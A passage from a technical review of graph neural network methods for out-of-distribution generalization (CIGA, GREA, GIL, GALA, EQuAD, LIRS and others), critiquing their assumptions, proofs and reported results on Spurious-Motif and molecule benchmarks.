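Invertible assembly fails if the base contains a second house, because one then can't tell from the graph which house is the motif. Resampling would easily equalize environment sizes, but it requires environment labels, which CIGA is meant to work without.

The fourth assumption uses entropy, H, which measures in bits how much a variable varies. Spurious-Motif satisfies it because every label has exactly one motif, so the motif's entropy given the label is zero. Real causes can vary more. If any of eight equally common groups can make a molecule active, C has 3 bits of entropy among active molecules. If those molecules have only four ring systems, S has at most 2 bits. If the groups in inactive molecules are at least as varied, and those molecules also have only four ring systems, the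 assumption fails even though the group fully determines activity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper on environment augmentation that it is usually unknown in practice whether the invariant or the spurious part correlates more strongly with the label.

The proof also relies on a false identity. To show that C gives at least as much information about the label as S, it equates I(C; Y) with H(Y) − H(C given Y), but the first term should be H(C). The conclusion can therefore fail even if the assumption holds. Suppose the motif disagrees with the label in 10% of training graphs, and the base is always a star or a wheel for +1 and a path or a ladder for −1, with equal probabilities. Given the label, the motif has 0.47 bits of entropy and the base has 1 bit, so the assumption holds. But the motif gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the base gives 1 bit, so the inequality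 in CIGAv2 rules out the correct split.

Another step in the proof assumes that C completely determines the label. Without label noise, S adds no information about the label once C is known, even if S depends on the label. The proof therefore doesn't cover the noisy labels that make the partially informative case different. Because of these gaps and the problem of the zero mutual information, the theorem provides little support for CIGA beyond the intuition behind it, and the case for the method has to rest mainly on experiments.

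### Results on Spurious-Motif

Chen and colleagues generated their own version of Spurious-Motif with 9,000 training graphs. As in the original, the test graphs have random bases and the data include a size shift. In a harder, "mixed" version, every node also has a feature that matches the graph's label with probability b. The table gives mean test accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. IRM used random environments. The in-distribution oracle is the accuracy of ordinary training on shuffled data. Two other baselines each correspond roughly to one half of CIGA, ASAP to the subgraph selection and CNC to the contrastive loss.

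| | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 | Mixed, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5% (3.5) | 55.5% (4.8) | 49.64% (4.6) | 41.4% (3.3) |
| IRM | 57.2% (4.0) | 61.7% (1.3) | 45.68% (4.9) | 40.7% (1.9) |
| DIR | 58.7% (11.9) | 48.7% (14.8) | 41.90% (9.4) | 38.6% (5.9) |
| ASAP | 64.9% (13.8) | 64.9% (10.6) | 57.29% (14.5) | 50.5% (4.9) |
| CNC | 70.4% (2.6) | 66.8% (9.4) | 50.25% (10.7) | 41.6% (1.9) |
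| CIGAv1 | 71.1% (3.6) | 63.2% (9.6) | 51.78% (7.3) | 49.0% (9.9) |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3% (9.1) | 69.3% (3.1) | 63.41% (7.4) | 54.3% (5.4) |
| In-distribution oracle | 88.70% (0.2) | 88.70% (0.2) | 88.70% (0.2) | 88.7% (0.3) |

At b = 0.9, CIGAv2 beats ERM by about 14 percentage points but remains 25 points below the oracle. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference from ERM is about 4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. CIGAv1's 2-point lead over ERM could easily be chance, as could CIGAv2's 6-point lead over ASAP, which has a standard error of about 7 points because ASAP's accuracy varied so much between runs. Chen and colleagues attribute high variance to the simplicity of the task, since only some random starting weights lead a GNN to the motif. A single trained model could therefore perform far from the average.

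Shortcut removal explains only part of CIGAv2's advantage. At b = 0.33, where there is almost no shortcut, CIGAv2 beats ERM by 18 points, a larger margin than at b = 0.9. Comparing graphs that have the same motif attached to many different bases may help a GNN recognize the motif or handle the size shift, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Tuning may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues chose α from seven values and β from four. Like Wu and colleagues, they used validation graphs without the spurious correlation. ERM has no penalty weights to tune, and DIR had four candidate values for its penalty weight.

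Chen and colleagues cite the weak results of DIR and CNC as strong evidence that both the subgraph selection and the objective are necessary. CNC's result at b = 0.9, about the same as ERM's, supports the need for subgraph selection. ASAP's results count against the need for the objective, at least for CIGAv1, which ASAP outscored at b = 0.9 in both versions of the dataset. But neither baseline is exactly CIGA with one part removed, because ASAP selects subgraphs differently and CNC uses the predictions of an ERM model to choose which graphs to compare.

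The 2023 paper has a cleaner comparison, which trains a GNN with CIGA's subgraph selector on only the ordinary classification loss. On the two-piece graphs whose invariant piece was more reliable, ERM scored 77.3%, this GNN scored 83.8%, and CIGA with the first version's objective scored 84.0%, so almost all the improvement over ERM came from the selector.

The results for DIR also differ from those of Wu and colleagues, who found that DIR beat ERM by six points at b = 0.9. In the re-test, DIR's score rose slightly, but ERM's rose by 16 points, putting it ahead of DIR. Chen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to DIR's code, which used the model from the last training epoch, although the paper said the model was chosen by validation performance. The two experiments also differed in their generated graphs and GNNs, so the re-test doesn't show how much model selection mattered. DIR's accuracy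 varied too much between runs to establish that it is worse than ERM, but its original advantage did not reappear. DIR also had no advantage in Miao and colleagues' test with GIN, where it scored slightly below ordinary training.

Both versions of Spurious-Motif have the fully informative structure. To test the other structure, Chen and colleagues converted images of coloured digits into graphs, with the same mismatch rates as the pooled two-piece data and its test environment. ERM scored 14.0%, CIGAv1 19.8% and CIGAv2 44.9%. The extra term in CIGAv2 helped greatly, but the method still did worse than random guessing on this two-class task, even though its validation data had the same reversed colours as the test set. A classifier that recognized every digit and ignored colour would be right about 75% of the time.

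## Generating or inferring environments, and when this is impossible

CIGA's contrastive loss favours whichever piece recurs most often among graphs with the same label, so on the pooled two-piece data it favours the base. IRM can avoid this mistake, but it needs real environments. Several methods try to produce the missing environments from the training graphs. Some recombine parts of these graphs into new ones. Others sort the graphs into groups and treat each group as an environment.

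### Recombining parts: GREA

*Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces GREA, which, like DIR, pairs each rationale with the non-rationale parts of other graphs. GREA combines the two parts by adding their vectors, whereas DIR multiplies their class scores.

1. A first GNN gives each node v a mask value m(v) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that v belongs to the rationale.
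2. A second GNN processes the whole graph and gives each node a vector h(v).
3. The rationale vector is the sum of m(v)·h(v) over all nodes, and the leftover vector is the sum of (1 − m(v))·h(v).
4. A classifier predicts the label from the rationale vector alone ("environment removal").
5. GREA adds the rationale vector of graph i to the leftover vector of every other graph j in the batch. The same classifier has to predict the label of graph i from each sum ("environment replacement").
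6. The two losses, with a weight on the second, update the selector and the predictor in alternating phases. The selector also incurs a penalty of |average m(v) − γ|, where γ is the intended size of the rationale.

At test time, GREA uses only the rationale vector. Working with vectors is fast and avoids deciding where to attach a piece of one molecule to another. But it also lets information about the base leak into the prediction through the mixed node vectors, as in CIGA. The soft mask adds a second leak, which grows with the number of base nodes. Suppose each of the five nodes of a house has a mask value of 0.9 and each base node has a value of 0.1. The house then has a total weight of 4.5, while the base has a total weight of 2 if it has 20 nodes and 10 if it has 100.

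Liu and colleagues tested GREA on seven molecule datasets and four polymer datasets, where it did better than DIR, IRM and several other methods. Replacement helped most on the smallest dataset, which contains the oxygen permeability of 595 polymers. There, GREA with GIN explained 93% of the variance with replacement and 40% without it. On the molecules, replacement raised GIN's ROC-AUC by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The polymer data were split randomly, so the large gain there shows a benefit from extra training examples rather than resistance to a shift. The comparison also doesn't include a GCN or GIN with ordinary training.

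More varied recombination does not always help. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) describes a successor to GREA whose leftover subgraphs formed 25 clusters on one molecule dataset, compared with GREA's 6. The extra variety improved accuracy on Spurious-Motif, where the shift is large, but could reduce it on molecule datasets with a small shift.

### Inferring environment labels: MoleOOD and GIL

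MoleOOD assigns each training graph to an environment without changing the graph. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations* that the obvious grouping, by scaffold (a molecule's ring systems and the links between them), would divide the 41,127 molecules in the HIV dataset into 19,076 environments. They choose a smaller number of environments, k, and train in two stages.

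1. An environment classifier receives a graph G and its label y, and outputs a probability q(e | G, y) for each of the k environments. A second GNN predicts the label from the graph and the environment, p(y | G, e). Training maximizes the average of log p(y | G, e) under q, minus a penalty for the distance between q and a prior such as the uniform distribution.
2. MoleOOD freezes both networks and assigns each training graph to its most likely environment. It then trains the final predictor on two terms. One is the gap between the predictor's log-probability for the label and the average of log p(y | G, e) over environments. The other is the ordinary loss, averaged first within each environment and then across environments.

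The final predictor splits each molecule into chemical fragments, encodes each fragment, and weights the fragments by their relevance to the whole molecule.

The first stage doesn't determine the environments. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the best possible value of the stage's objective by ignoring e and predicting the pooled probability of each label, but other solutions reach the same value. For example, a house on a path has the label +1 in 35% of cases in the pooled two-piece data. With two equally likely environments, a probability of 70% in one and 0% in the other fits as well as 35% in both. If the network ignores e, the ERM predictor minimizes both terms of the second stage, so MoleOOD reduces to ordinary training.

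Yang and colleagues found that inferred environments gave a slightly higher ROC-AUC than the supplied ones on three versions of a drug dataset. The gain was 1.3 percentage points when the data were split by laboratory test, 0.4 by scaffold and 1.7 by size. With five runs each, only the gain on the size split clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The fragment-based network contributed more, beating a plain GIN by 2.1 to 3.3 points with ordinary training. The full method added another 0.7 to 1.8 points.

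GIL (graph invariant learning) infers environments from the part of each graph that it discards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train its components together:

1. A GNN scores the edges, and GIL keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores as the invariant subgraph.
2. A second GNN turns each leftover into a vector. The k-means algorithm, which groups nearby points, divides these vectors into two to four clusters, and each cluster becomes an environment.
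3. A third GNN and a classifier predict the label from the selected subgraph.

The loss is the average risk over the inferred environments plus

λ · the sum, over all network weights, of the variance between environments of the risk's derivative with respect to that weight.

The penalty is zero if every environment would change the weights in the same way. IRMv1 instead requires the derivative with respect to its single dummy weight to be zero in each environment.

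On Spurious-Motif, GIL's clusters matched the three bases (trees, ladders and wheels) by the end of training. When 80% of training bases matched the label and the test bases were random, GIL reached 51.2% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for DIR and 37.8% for ERM. When 90% matched, GIL scored 46.0% and GSAT 44.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

GIL's theory, like GSAT's, assumes that any noise in the label is independent of the graph, which is false for the two-piece graphs. There, the clusters are misleading even if GIL correctly selects the motifs. The clusters are then "star" and "path". In the "star" cluster, 94% of graphs with a house have the label +1, compared with 35% in the "path" cluster, so the motif looks unstable. If GIL selects the bases, the clusters are "house" and "cycle". In the "house" cluster, 94% of graphs with a star have the label +1, compared with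 65% in the "cycle" cluster. The base therefore looks more stable than the motif, and predicting from it also gives a lower loss.

No clustering of individual pieces could recover the true environments in this example, because stars are equally common in both environments, and so are houses. The environments differ only in how often the pieces match the label.

### How recombination can reinforce a mistake

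Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that recombination can make the motif useless. This can happen in the pooled data, where the motif disagrees with the label in 25% of graphs and the base in 15%, if the selector mistakes each base for the rationale and each motif for the leftover. The proof follows from counting the new graphs labelled +1.

1. Each new graph takes its label and its base from the same original graph. Of the bases from graphs labelled +1, 85% are stars, so the base still disagrees with the label in 15% of the new graphs.
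2. Each new graph takes its motif from any training graph, whatever its label. The two labels are equally common, so half of all motifs are houses and half are cycles.
3. Half of the new graphs labelled +1 therefore contain a cycle. The same holds for −1 with the motifs exchanged, so the motif disagrees with the label in 50% of the new graphs.

A correct selection has the opposite effect.

| Data | Motif disagrees with label | Base disagrees with label |
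|---|---|---|
| Original training graphs | 25% | 15% |
| Recombined, selection correct | 25% | 50% |
| Recombined, selection reversed | 50% | 15% |

Recombination therefore reinforces whichever part of the graph the selector already picks. On these data, training tends to favor the wrong part at first, because predicting from the base gives a lower training loss. The proposition covers only the case where the selector swaps the two parts completely. If it keeps the house and part of the base, both remain linked to the label after recombination.

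### Two sources with the same pooled data

Inferring environments has a more basic problem that does not depend on the algorithm. In Chen and colleagues' example, the motif disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs in both environments, while the base disagrees in 10% of graphs in the first environment and 30% in the second. The motif and base are independent given the label, so the probability of each combination is a product. In the first environment, for example, both match the label in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of graphs.

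| Pieces that match the label | Environment (0.2, 0.1) | Environment (0.2, 0.3) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| motif only | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| base only | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In a second source, the base has a constant error rate of 20%, and the motif has 10% in one environment and 30% in the other. This swaps the "motif only" and "base only" rows, which are equal in the pooled column, so the pooled data are identical for both sources. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data has to treat the sources alike. If it selects the motif, it is right for the first source and wrong for the second. If it chooses at random, its chances of being right for the two sources add up to at most 100%. More data or a better network cannot help. Environment labels make the problem easy, because they show which piece has a constant error rate.

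*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had already published such a counterexample for data other than graphs, and it doesn't need equal error rates. In the first of its two sources, feature 1 has an error rate of 25% in both environments, while feature 2 has 20% in one and 10% in the other. In the second source, feature 2 has 15% in both environments, while feature 1 has 20% in one and 30% in the other. Pooling the environments in either source gives error rates of 25% for feature 1 and 15% for feature 2. The first source is the running example, with feature 1 as the motif and feature 2 as the base. More generally, *ZIN* proves that for any pooled distribution that includes a spurious feature linked to the label, some other process generates the same data but has different invariant features.

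Experiments on two datasets of coloured digit images confirmed this. The label has a stable relation to the digit's shape in one dataset and to its colour in the other. EIIL, which infers environments from the predictions of an ERM model, did well on only one of them.

| Test accuracy | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
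| IRM, true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The second dataset shows that EIIL relied on the weaker feature. In the first dataset, that feature happened to be the invariant one, so that result alone would suggest that EIIL had learned to find invariant features.

### Two assumptions, and whether anyone could check them

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for learning invariant subgraphs without environment labels.

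*Variation sufficiency* requires that every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant subgraph's relation to the label stays the same. If a spurious subgraph predicted the label with a 15% error rate in every training environment, even a learner with environment labels could not distinguish it from an invariant subgraph.

*Variation consistency*, as Chen and colleagues explain it, requires the same piece, either the motif or the base, to have the stronger link to the label in every training environment. Their formal statement requires only that H(C given Y) differ from H(S given Y) in every training environment. This does not exclude the example it was meant to exclude, because the motif's error rate of 20% gives a different entropy from the base's 10% or 30%. The intended version does exclude it, because the base has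 the stronger link in one environment and the weaker link in the other.

A practitioner without environment labels can't verify either assumption. Checking the first requires measuring how each spurious subgraph relates to the class label in each environment, so one must know both the environments and the spurious subgraphs. With environment labels, one could find some features whose relation to the class label changes, but couldn't tell whether a feature that seems stable is invariant or just hasn't varied in the data collected so far. Checking the second assumption also requires knowing which subgraph is invariant and which is spurious.

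Chemical knowledge might support an assumption in a particular case. Chen and colleagues argue that the way a dataset was collected is unlikely to reverse the relative strength of a functional group and a scaffold. This is plausible for a well-understood functional group, but a chemist could also mark such a group directly.

The assumptions are not sufficient even together. Both sources in Lin and colleagues' counterexample satisfy the intended version of variation consistency, although Chen and colleagues state that this assumption resolves the counterexample. The spurious feature varies in both sources. Its link to the label is always stronger than the invariant feature's in the first (20% and 10%, against 25%) and always weaker in the second (20% and 30%, against 15%). The pooled data are still identical, so no algorithm can succeed on both. A learner also needs to know whether the invariant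 or the spurious feature has the stronger link, and the same unknown limits CIGA.

### GALA: learning from an assistant's mistakes

GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), Chen and colleagues' method, keeps CIGA's subgraph selector and contrastive loss but changes which graphs the loss compares.

1. Train an assistant, usually an ordinary GNN with ERM, to predict the labels.
2. Divide the training graphs into those the assistant labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly.
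3. For each graph in a batch, find graphs with the same label but a different assistant prediction. The selected subgraphs of these pairs should look alike.
4. Find graphs with a different label but the same assistant prediction. Their selected subgraphs should look different.
5. Update the selector and classifier on the classification loss plus the contrastive loss.

On the pooled two-piece data, the assistant predicts the label from the base and is right 85% of the time. The base therefore matches the label in every graph the assistant classifies correctly and in none that it misclassifies. The motif matches the label in 75% of graphs in both groups. The table shows how often the paired graphs that GALA compares share each piece.

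| Selected piece | Pairs that should look alike | Pairs that should look different |
|---|---|---|
| motif | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| base | 0% | 100% |

GALA's loss therefore favours the motif, whereas CIGA's favours the base. The assistant's mistakes supply graphs in which the shortcut fails.

If the motif has the stronger link to the label, the same calculation gives the opposite answer. In Lin and colleagues' second source, where the motif is the invariant feature, the motif does not match the label in 15% of graphs, and the base does not match it in 25% on average. An ERM assistant then follows the motif, so the two rows of the table change places and the loss favours the base, although the base is spurious. Chen and colleagues argue that GALA also works in this situation. They state in Theorem 4.1 that its objective finds the invariant subgraph under both assumptions, provided that the spurious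 subgraphs on the two sides of the split give no information about each other once the label is known. Independently drawn graphs always satisfy this condition, so the condition does not exclude this source. Since the pooled data are the same for both sources, the guarantee cannot hold for both.

### The two-piece experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on three classes of graphs, each made of a base and a motif. A piece with strength 0.8 is the one matched to the label in 80% of graphs and is chosen at random from three options in the rest. In the test data, the base's strength falls to 0.33 while the motif's stays the same. The column headings give the training strengths of the motif and the base, and the entries are mean test accuracies over five runs. "Selector with ERM" is a GNN that selects a subgraph but is trained only on the ordinary classification loss.

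| Method | Motif 0.8, base 0.6 | Motif 0.8, base 0.7 | Motif 0.8, base 0.9 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33% | 75.65% | 51.37% | 42.73% |
| IRM, random environments | 78.32% | 75.13% | 50.76% | 41.32% |
| Selector with ERM | 83.84% | 83.05% | 53.37% | 38.28% |
| GREA | 82.86% | 82.72% | 50.34% | 39.01% |
| MoleOOD | 49.93% | 49.85% | 38.49% | 34.81% |
| GIL | 83.51% | 82.67% | 51.76% | 40.07% |
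| CIGA | 84.03% | 83.21% | 57.87% | 43.62% |
| GALA | 84.27% | 83.65% | 76.42% | 72.50% |
| Oracle | 84.73% | 85.42% | 84.28% | 78.38% |

GREA and GIL score within about three points of the selector with ERM in every column, usually slightly below it. On these data, neither recombination nor clustering improves on the selector. When the base has the stronger link, every method except GALA and MoleOOD loses at least 25 points between the first column and the third, and MoleOOD starts much lower.

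MoleOOD's performance is harder to interpret. It trails ERM by 27 points even when the motif dominates and ordinary training works well, so the impossibility result can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues suspect that MoleOOD failed to infer reliable environments. Its original design also depends on splitting molecules into chemical fragments, which these synthetic graphs don't contain.

In the last column, GALA scores 29 points higher than CIGA, far more than the variation between runs, and comes within 6 points of the oracle. On graphs made from coloured digits, GALA reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 21.6% for ERM and 15.8% for CIGA. Chen and colleagues did not include Lin and colleagues' version of these graphs, in which colour is the invariant feature. They also report smaller gains on molecules.

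In the first two columns, GALA nearly matches the oracle although the motif has the stronger link, which seems to contradict the calculation above. One possible reason is that GALA starts with ten epochs of ordinary training, which on these data already favours the motif. Another possible reason is that Chen and colleagues chose GALA's penalty weight, type of assistant and way of pairing graphs using a validation set whose base strength was 0.2 lower than in training, with a minimum of one third. The training and validation sets are thus two environments that differ only in the strength of the base, which is the information that pooled data lack. All the methods used the same validation set, but some had fewer settings to adjust with it. For example, GREA's penalty weight was fixed at 1.

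The experiment therefore shows that comparing graphs across an assistant model's mistakes works very well when the shortcut dominates, but it does not show that GALA can determine whether the shortcut dominates from pooled training data alone.

### What environments and other information can add

Work from 2026 examines what a learner can identify when the environments are known. The results concern regression and linear models rather than graphs, but the limits they establish probably apply to graph methods too. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that any set of variables that includes all the direct causes of a label is invariant, as long as it contains nothing that the label influences. In the fully informative structure, for example, a house together with its base has as stable a relation to the label as the house alone. The direct causes are the smallest invariant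 set only if the environments meet two conditions.

The environments also have to differ in enough ways. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a criterion for a linear model with normally distributed features: some difference between environments must expose every spurious direction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that spurious variables must not be able to compensate exactly for an invariant variable the learner omits. Variation sufficiency is weaker than these conditions because it considers each spurious subgraph separately. Two spurious features can each have a relation to the label that changes across environments while the relation between their sum and the label stays constant, as in the earlier example with strengths of 2 and 1.

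Graph methods published since 2023 continue to replace environment labels with assumptions about the data. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) adds the estimated stable vector of one graph to the leftover vectors of others, as GREA does, and also infers environments by k-means clustering. It therefore still depends on an initial split that may be wrong. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) removes edges that seem spurious and assumes that the invariant subgraph correlates strongly with the label. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* assumes that shifts change only the spurious subgraph. These assumptions may hold for a given dataset, but they cannot be confirmed from the pooled training graphs.

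Lin and colleagues use additional information about each example, such as the date or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into K groups from this information alone. For each group, it compares the loss of a shared classifier with the loss of a classifier trained for that group. ZIN trains the grouping to maximize the total difference, and the representation to keep both this difference and the overall loss small. The representation should keep a feature only if its relation to the label stays the same under every grouping by date or place. Because the grouping does not use the graph or its label, it cannot directly split the graphs by whether the motif predicts the label correctly, which would destroy the motif's invariance.

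In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ZIN did about as well as IRM did with true environment labels. Chen and colleagues object that the auxiliary information ZIN uses is often unavailable for graphs, and that one cannot verify that it meets the necessary conditions without further assumptions. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) warns that a dataset's metadata may not correspond to its true environments, but ZIN does not need an exact correspondence. The date of a laboratory test could be enough if the spurious correlations changed over time and the effect of the invariant subgraph did not.

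## Learning the spurious features first and then removing them

GALA first trains an assistant model that relies on the shortcut, then looks for the invariant subgraph. *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole method, LIRS, on this order. LIRS first learns features that describe the spurious part of each graph, then trains a new GNN with an extra loss intended to remove those features. Two earlier methods, DisC and EQuAD, work in the same order but find the spurious features differently.

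### Easy graphs and hard graphs

DisC relies on the observation that a network often learns a shortcut before the real pattern. In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a "bias" GNN and a "causal" GNN together.

1. A small network gives each edge a weight c between 0 and 1, based on the features of its two end nodes. The causal GNN receives the graph with edge weights c, and the bias GNN receives it with weights 1 − c.
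2. The bias GNN minimizes (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of the ordinary loss. With q = 0.7, a graph with p = 0.9 has a factor of 0.93 and one with p = 0.1 a factor of 0.20, so the bias GNN concentrates on graphs it already finds easy.
3. The causal GNN minimizes the ordinary loss, with each graph weighted by the bias GNN's share of the two GNNs' combined loss. If the causal GNN gives the correct label 50%, the weight is 0.77 when the bias GNN gives it 10%, and 0.13 when the bias GNN gives it 90%.
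4. Later in training, DisC also swaps the bias vectors of different graphs, much as GREA swaps leftovers.

Fan and colleagues tested DisC on graphs made from images of digits with coloured backgrounds. When 80% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, an ordinary GCN reached 50.4% accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, and DisC reached 82.6%. When the share was 95%, the GCN reached 13.5% and DisC 63.5%. DIR stayed at about 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten digits.

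These gains did not carry over to motifs. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, found that DisC scored between 47% and 55% on Spurious-Motif, usually below ERM. On two-piece graphs with a motif strength of 0.8 and a base strength of 0.7, DisC scored 54.3% and ERM scored 75.7%. They attribute this to DisC's need for a strong shortcut. Like GALA's assistant, the bias GNN learns the motif when the motif is the more reliable piece. But DisC also failed to beat ERM when the base had strength 0.9. Its edge weights may also contribute, since they depend only on the features of the two nodes each edge connects, which reveal little about a motif defined by its shape.

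### Finding the base by its size

EQuAD, the method that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the spurious features without using the labels.

1. A GNN learns to maximize the average mutual information between each node's vector and the vector of the whole graph. This is the *infomax* objective. If most nodes belong to the base, a graph vector that describes the base agrees with more of them than one that describes the motif.
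2. A simple classifier predicts the label from these graph vectors. Its outputs indicate how strongly each graph's base suggests each label.
3. A new GNN trains on the ordinary loss plus a second loss that compares its predictions with the outputs from step 2. Graphs whose base suggests the wrong label get more weight.

The theorem behind step 1 assumes that S and C have equal entropy. It also assumes that every base node carries between δ₁ and δ₂ more information about S than about C, and that the same is true of every motif node with S and C swapped. Under these assumptions, the graph vector contains only spurious features if the base has more than δ₂/δ₁ times as many nodes as the motif. For example, if δ₁ is 0.2 bits and δ₂ is 0.6 bits, the theorem requires a base of more than 15 nodes for a five-node house motif.

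The size assumption adds information that pooled labels lack. In the earlier example of two sources with identical pooled data, EQuAD would treat the larger piece as spurious in both. This would be correct when the invariant piece is smaller, as with a functional group on a large scaffold, but wrong when the property depends on most of the molecule.

On Spurious-Motif, EQuAD's accuracy fell from 74.6% at b = 0.33 to 69.5% at b = 0.9, while CIGA's fell from 72.9% to 58.9%. On two-piece graphs with a motif strength of 0.7 and a base strength of 0.9, EQuAD reached 72.0% and ERM 42.7%. GALA scored 49.7% on the same graphs, compared with 72.5% in its own paper, because Yao and colleagues had switched off its resampling of graphs. EQuAD also ran without resampling, but its loss still included weights that served a similar purpose.

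### Stopping after some of the invariant features

LIRS keeps this general plan and also explains why direct methods often do no better than ERM. An active molecule may contain several functional groups, each with a stable relation to activity. Once a method has learned one group that fits the training labels, learning the others does little to reduce its training loss. It can then fail on a test molecule that contains only one of the others.

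The supporting proofs, which cover linear models, show that a classifier using the sum of all invariant features approximately satisfies V-REx and IRMv1 when the label noise is small. Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that different combinations of features can produce the same sum. This does not prove that training omits any invariant feature.

Their main evidence is an experiment on a version of Spurious-Motif with three invariant motifs attached to each base. For every test graph that a model classified correctly, they removed two of the three motifs at random and recorded the change in the probability of the correct label. A model that recognizes all three motifs should stay confident whichever one is left. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the measured changes and the ideal of no change. In its usual form, this distance is the average absolute change in probability.

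| Method | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| V-REx | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GREA | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GIL | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| LIRS | 0.15 | 0.16 |

LIRS's predictions changed least, but the comparison leaves out ERM, which can also stop before learning every motif, so it is not evidence that the direct search for invariance causes the problem. Removing motifs also changes the average of the node vectors, which these GNNs use as their readout. If a graph has three five-node motifs on a 15-node base, removing two of them cuts the motifs' share of the nodes from 50% to 25%. This could lower the confidence of even a model that has learned every motif.

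A second experiment measures accuracy instead. Graphs with houses or cranes have one label, and graphs with diamonds or cycles have the other. Half the training graphs contain both motifs of their class and half contain one, while every test graph contains one. A classifier that recognized only houses and gave every graph without a house the second label would be right on 87.5% of the training graphs but 75% of the test graphs.

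| Test accuracy | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 72.8% | 63.8% |
| IRM | 76.0% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 79.0% | 73.8% | 65.3% |
| GIL | 77.2% | 73.9% | 68.9% |
| GREA | 79.7% | 73.0% | 69.9% |
| CIGA | 76.9% | 71.7% | 66.8% |
| EQuAD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 69.8% |
| LIRS | 82.2% | 75.3% | 71.3% |

LIRS leads ERM by more than 7 points at b = 0.4 and b = 0.9. With four runs per method, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Its lead over the next-best method is at most 1.5 points.

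LIRS also had information its competitors lacked. On the Spurious-Motif datasets, according to the paper's appendix, it used the true motif nodes instead of estimating them. This apparently applies to both experiments, so they show what the strategy can achieve when the invariant subgraph is already known. The appendix's running-time breakdown lists no estimation step for GOOD-Motif, so LIRS may have used the true nodes there too.

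### How LIRS works

Without marked motifs, LIRS proceeds in five steps.

1. GSAT, trained on the labels, scores the edges of each graph. The 8 or 12 highest-scoring edges are the first estimate of the invariant subgraph.
2. LIRS removes this subgraph and measures how much the predicted probability of the correct label falls. It accepts the estimate if the fall exceeds a threshold τ of 0.2 or 0.3.
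3. A GNN trains with *biased infomax*, which maximizes

   (the sum of I(h_i; h_G) over base nodes − the sum of I(h_i; h_G) over motif nodes) / the number of nodes,

   where h_i is a node's vector and h_G the graph's. The minus sign pushes the graph vector away from the motif, so the base need not be much larger. For graphs whose estimate failed step 2, LIRS uses ordinary infomax.
4. The k-means algorithm divides the graph vectors of each class into 3, 5 or 10 clusters. A linear classifier then learns to predict the clusters, which gives each graph a probability s_j for each cluster j of its class.
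5. A new GNN trains from scratch on the ordinary loss plus λ times a cluster loss, −w · the sum of s_j log ŝ_j over clusters j. The probabilities ŝ_j come from a second output layer.

Clustering within classes addresses a weakness of EQuAD, whose classifier captures only differences between classes. If 80% of the graphs in both classes have a star as their base and the rest have a path, a linear classifier outputs ½ for both bases and cannot tell them apart, but clustering within a class still can. In this example, though, the base does not predict the label, so there is no shortcut to remove. Yao and colleagues found that clustering within classes helped greatly on the size split of GOOD-Motif, where each base is about equally common in every class. That gain must come from something other than removing a correlation between base and label.

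The weight w equals (1 − s^γ)/γ, where s is the probability that the linear classifier assigns to the graph's own cluster. With γ = 0.5, w is 0.10 for s = 0.9 and 0.59 for s = 0.5. Yao and colleagues intend this weighting to strengthen rare groups, but it does so only if the classifier is less certain about them, so a small, clearly separate cluster gets the same low weight as a large one.

The argument for the cluster loss has a more serious gap. If all clusters of a class count equally, a GNN that uses only the motif minimizes the loss by giving each cluster the same probability. A GNN that also uses the base can reach a lower loss. For a graph with cluster probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, equal outputs have a loss of 1.10 before weighting, while outputs that match these probabilities have a loss of 0.64. As written, the loss therefore favors features of the base. The appendix acknowledges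 that some solutions use spurious features and suggests an extra term that pulls the outputs towards equality, but reports that this term made little difference. The theory thus does not explain why LIRS works, and EQuAD's argument for its second loss has the same gap.

Tuning could account for some of LIRS's gains. Its listed settings allow 225 combinations on synthetic data and 900 on molecules, compared with four penalty weights each for IRM and V-REx.

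### When the first estimate is wrong

Every base node that GSAT mistakes for part of the motif changes sign in the biased infomax objective, and so does every motif node that it misses. Yao and colleagues derive the resulting error as

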